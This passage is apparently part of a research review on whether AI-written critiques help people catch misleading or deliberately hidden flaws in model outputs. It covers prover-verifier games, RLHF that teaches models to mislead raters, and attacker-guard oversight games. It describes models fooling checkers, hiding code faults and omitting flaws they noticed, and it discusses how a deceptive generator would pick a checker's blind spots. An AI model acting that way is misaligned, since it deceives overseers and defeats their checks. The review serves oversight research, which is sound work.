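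The measure has a narrow range. Suppose people compare the chosen answer with an answer picked at random from the same pair. Half the time the two answers are the same, which counts as half a win, so even a perfect choice scores only 75%, while choosing by coin toss scores 50%.

On summaries, detection outperformed critique, and the gap stayed about the same size as the models became more capable. On artificial tasks, detection was ahead on logic puzzles but behind on addition and reading comprehension. The researchers saw no clear sign that better models would close the gap in general. A flaw that a critic can detect but not explain would be ideal for a deceptive generator, because the critic would give the rater nothing to check.

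However, part of the gap may not be hidden knowledge about flaws. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that a model could learn to recognise a careless contractor's writing style and mark an answer down for that, without noticing anything wrong with the answer.

CriticGPT's results point in the other direction. Critics caught about 54% of the planted bugs on which the best tampering classifier was most confidently wrong, so a critic can explain some bugs that a classifier misses. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier is not enough to bring out what a model knows. But they selected these cases because the classifier had failed, so the 54% doesn't measure how often a classifier detects bugs that a critic can't explain, and that gap may remain.

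Saunders and colleagues suggested, for example, that if no rater knows about a certain kind of security hole, a classifier trained on raters' labels will treat code with that hole as safe. A critic could still describe the hole, and a rater could then confirm it.

A critic might also notice a flaw and leave it out. In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with something wrong in them, such as a picture that contradicted the text, and did not ask them to look for problems. The five models whose reasoning could be compared with their final answers left out, on average, 46% of the flaws they had identified in their reasoning, from 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68% for Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision. The researchers attribute this to the models' tendency to comply with the request. A critic whose whole task is to list flaws has less reason to leave them out, unless it is itself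 deceptive and shares the generator's aim. None of these results shows how often a deceptive critic would withhold flaws.

Even a correct explanation doesn't help if nobody checks it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a weaker AI judge decided whether a stronger model's solution to a programming or logic problem was right. The stronger model argued for its solution, and in some trials a critic also gave its view. Adding the critic significantly improved the judge's decisions for three of five pairs of models. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Adding it made no significant difference to those judges' decisions, and they became much less likely to check the solution themselves.

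The models in that experiment were not trying to deceive anyone. A deceptive generator could choose a flaw that the critic is no better than the judge at finding, even if the critic is better on average. If the judge also checked less because a critic had already looked, the judge could be more likely to miss the flaw than without the critic.

### The case for planted flaws

The worst-case argument assumes a very capable opponent, but a real one may know much less. In the first example, a generator that picked one of the three types at random would face a catch rate of 53%, not 10%. If it correctly identified the type caught least often half the time and otherwise picked mishandled inputs, the rate would be 35%.

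People who plant flaws also choose which ones to plant. CriticGPT's contractors could practise against a critic, which gave them an advantage over a generator that never learns which of its flaws went uncaught. The resulting catch rate is an average over flaws that the contractors picked partly because a critic tended to miss them.

A deceptive plan may also need several flaws. If a checker independently has a 10% chance of catching each one, it will catch at least one of five flaws 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵) and at least one of 20 flaws 88% of the time. A single catch could make people examine everything else the generator had written.

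The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If all 20 flaws exploit the same blind spot, the checker might catch all of them or none, and its chance of catching any would still be 10%. A careful generator would have good reason to reuse a kind of flaw that had worked before. Some plans also need only one flaw, such as a hidden way into a system.

Planted flaws are most useful for ruling out weak critics. A generator that can use every type of flaw in the planted set and has access to the catch rates can choose the type the critic catches least often, and the catch rate for that type can't be higher than the average. So if a critic catches 40% of planted flaws, it will catch at most 40% of the flaws that the generator picks to avoid it, and a developer can reject it without further testing. But a high catch rate isn't enough to accept a critic, since one that catches 95% of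 planted flaws could still miss every flaw of a type that makes up 5% of them.

Experimenters can make the screen stricter by planting enough flaws of each type to measure a separate catch rate, then publishing the lowest rate along with the average. To be 95% confident that a critic misses fewer than one in 20 flaws of a given type, they would need to plant about 60 and see it catch them all. A dozen types would require more than 700 planted flaws, and the test would still cover only the types the experimenters had thought of.

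## Experiments with errors selected or trained to mislead

A few experiments have studied errors that checkers tend to miss and that arise through selection or training, so nobody has to devise them. No model in these experiments set out to deceive anyone unprompted, but some of the errors are closer to chosen flaws than a bug planted by a contractor is. The methods ranged from selecting hard cases to rewarding a model for fooling its checker.

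### Hard pairs from programming contests

McAleese and colleagues used selection, the mildest way of making errors misleading, in their test with hard programming-contest problems. Critiques did not significantly help contractors pick the correct one of two ChatGPT solutions.

ChatGPT rarely solved problems this hard, so the researchers had to generate many solutions to find one that passed. Easier problems would have needed fewer attempts, but contractors could then have told the two programs apart unless they had very little time.

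The contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. The researchers plausibly attribute the critic's failure to unequal computing power. If ChatGPT solves a problem once in 50 attempts, finding a correct program takes about 50 attempts, but the critic had only one attempt at each program. To see why the incorrect program fails, the critic may need to understand the problem about as well as a model that solves it.

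This result is weak evidence against critiques in general. The researchers tested one early critic, without the search procedure they later added to CriticGPT, and did not study in depth whether more computing power would help. The task was also harder for a critic than finding a planted bug, because a false alarm about the correct program could cancel out a good comment about the faulty one.

The test also only weakly imitates a deliberately chosen flaw. The researchers selected pairs that were hard to judge, but the faulty programs contained ChatGPT's ordinary mistakes. Selecting errors that the critic misses would make the test much harder. If a critic catches 95% of faulty programs and its misses are independent, it still has a 92% chance of missing at least one of 50 faulty programs (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

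Later work suggests that critiques can help with contest problems. Elasky and colleagues tested three of their five pairs of models on 976 such problems. In one pair, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 14 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, it made no significant difference. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement. The judges were AI models, however, so the 2024 result is still the one that applies to people.

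### Training a model to win approval

Training can favour misleading errors even if nobody wants them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). One answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs.

The rewards imitated human approval. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other.

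The researchers then asked people to judge answers to 250 questions for each task, from before and after training, without seeing critiques. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes for each program, which they could run.

| | Questions, specialised reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
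| People's error rate, before and after training | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. People judging answers from the model trained with the specialised reward did worse than chance.

The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people either. When the researchers rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

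Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had found that such a detector almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them when a trigger appeared. On programs from Wen and colleagues' model, it did little better than guessing. In this case, success on deliberately produced flaws did not carry over to unintended ones, although this kind of detector does not write critiques.

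### Doubts about the cause

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later cast doubt on how ordinary this training was in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that it cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the questions.

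The reward models had no access to the story and couldn't recognise the right answer. The model being trained usually couldn't work out the answer, but it could still get a high score with a persuasive argument.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer base model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. They then cut the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the missing text was probably not the only cause of the original result.

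The follow-up researchers tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but nobody has shown how much of the effect this explains. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators can't read everything either.

The human error rates are still valid for the models people judged, but the re-examination weakens the claim that standard training produces such models. A competent developer would give the model the whole story, and answering correctly would then be an easier way for it to earn approval.

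However, developers can't always supply the missing information. When a task is too difficult for anyone to judge reliably, the reward may again depend more on whether an answer sounds right than on whether it is. Researchers most want critics for these tasks, and a critic that found the relevant evidence could increase the reward for honest answers. Such a critic might also have helped Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who had three minutes when reading a 5,000-token story in full would take about fifteen.

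### Training a model to fool its checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model directly for errors that its checker accepted. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

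The training went in rounds:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. As the "sneaky" prover, it earned rewards for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.
3. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's examples and started another round.

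The sneaky prover's errors were therefore intentional in that the researchers asked for them and rewarded the ones that worked. The flaws became subtler over the rounds. GPT-4 rated a growing share of each wrong solution as sound, but still gave at least one part a very low score.

Contractors also became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions from one round to the next. But this finding comes from a pilot with only ten contractors, who had a minute for each solution. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness could have caused some of the decline, and practice could have hidden some of it. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

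The main study was much larger, with 75 contractors, 45 seconds for each solution and nearly 16,000 judgements, but it left out the sneaky solutions. All its solutions, correct and incorrect, came from the helpful prover, so the errors were accidental. Contractors judged solutions from later training rounds more accurately and quickly. The evidence that training against a small checker makes honest solutions easier for people to check is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a model trained to fool the checker also fools people.

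The same study shows that a model's answers can become harder to check even when the model is not rewarded for misleading. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer, it solved more problems, but contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions.

The verifier also improved. After each round, the researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack it, and these generally needed more training to succeed. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack after the first round, within the 8,000 training steps allowed. Some attacks still worked on the smaller verifiers until the fifth round.

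A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The researchers suspected that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model that resembles it, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If their suspicion is right, a company that uses the same model as generator and critic may not be able to fix the critic's weaknesses just by training it on errors it missed.

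The verifier gave only a score, and contractors saw no critiques. GPT-4 gave the faulty parts low scores, so a stronger critic might have been able to direct people to them. Kirchner and colleagues proposed using the sneaky prover to plant flaws for training critics, and McAleese and colleagues also recommended this for future work. Such flaws might resemble a model's own errors more closely than a contractor's edits do.

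### Models told to plant flaws

A model can be instructed to plant and hide a flaw without being trained to do so. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used such instructions to study how the chance of successful oversight changes when the supervised model is more capable than its supervisor. They set up four games between an attacker, which tries to defeat oversight, and a guard, which tries to stop the attacker. In one game, the attacker adds a hidden fault to a program and the guard inspects the code. AI models played both sides, and no people judged the results.

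The researchers gave each model separate ratings as attacker and guard, using the Elo system from chess. The guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − guard's rating) / 400)).

A guard with the same rating as its attacker wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They assumed that a model's rating in a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps. The slope of that line can differ between the two sides, so using better models on both sides can shift the balance between them.

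For example, a guard that starts 150 points ahead of the attacker has a 70% chance of winning. Suppose a developer replaces both models with ones that are 200 points better in general ability, and each of those points adds 1 point to the attacker's rating but only 0.25 to the guard's. The attacker gains 200 points and the guard gains 50, which erases the guard's lead. Its chance of winning falls to 50%, even though it is better at its job than before.

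In the code game, attackers improved faster than guards as general ability increased, because stronger models more often produced a program that met the game's technical requirements. Among those programs, faults from more capable models were no more likely to get past the guard.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each would both succeed 64% of the time. Even with the best number of steps, the estimate for the code game was 10%.

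This 10% is an extrapolation. In the matches themselves, even the strongest attackers did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest guards. The researchers say the planted flaws were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people.

Debate, another of the games, was closer to using a critic. Two models argued for opposite answers, and a third, acting as the guard, judged which was right. On the main set of questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge. On one of the other three sets, ability made little difference to either side. The estimated success rate across a 400-point gap was 51.7%, the highest of the four games, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

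Yang, Lee and colleagues reported in *CyberDual* (October 2026) that AI reviewers working without people caught 85% to 91% of the flaws that AI agents planted.

### The missing combination

The most direct test of whether critiques help people find deliberately planted flaws would have an AI generator try to mislead, a critic write critiques of its answers, and people judge those answers with and without the critiques. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

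Some recent experiments studied how people respond to misleading AI behaviour but did not give them AI-written critiques. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes one in which GPT-4.5 tried to persuade people of positions the researchers had assigned to it, some of them false. Shi and colleagues had people judge deceptive behaviour by AI models with help from an AI assistant, which offered suggested answers or smaller questions.

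| Study | What produced the errors | Meant to mislead? | Who judged | Critiques? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, misleading summaries | Contractors' writing | Yes | People | Yes |
| McAleese and colleagues, contest problems | ChatGPT's mistakes, in pairs selected for difficulty | No | People | Yes |
| Elasky and colleagues | Models' ordinary mistakes | No | AI models | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues | Training for approval | No | People | No |
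| Kirchner and colleagues, pilot | Training to fool a verifier | Yes | People | No |
| Engels and colleagues, code game | Instructions to hide a fault | Yes | AI models | No |

The 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues is still the closest to the full test, but it used misleading summaries written by people who had not practised against the critic.

A test with a deceptive AI system would also need a reliable record of what the system did wrong. In one case, Shi and colleagues' raters seemed to rely too much on the assistant's verdict that an AI agent was acting suspiciously, but the researchers read the transcript and found that the agent had done what the assistant described. The answer key had apparently recorded whether the agent's hidden task succeeded, not whether the agent had behaved suspiciously, so raters who noticed real misconduct were marked wrong.

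Kirchner and colleagues' materials avoid much of this difficulty because every problem has a known answer. A researcher could show the sneaky prover's solutions to two groups of people, give one group a critic's comments, and mix in enough correct solutions to measure false alarms. This would test whether critiques help people find errors written by a model trained to get them past a checker, though only in school mathematics.
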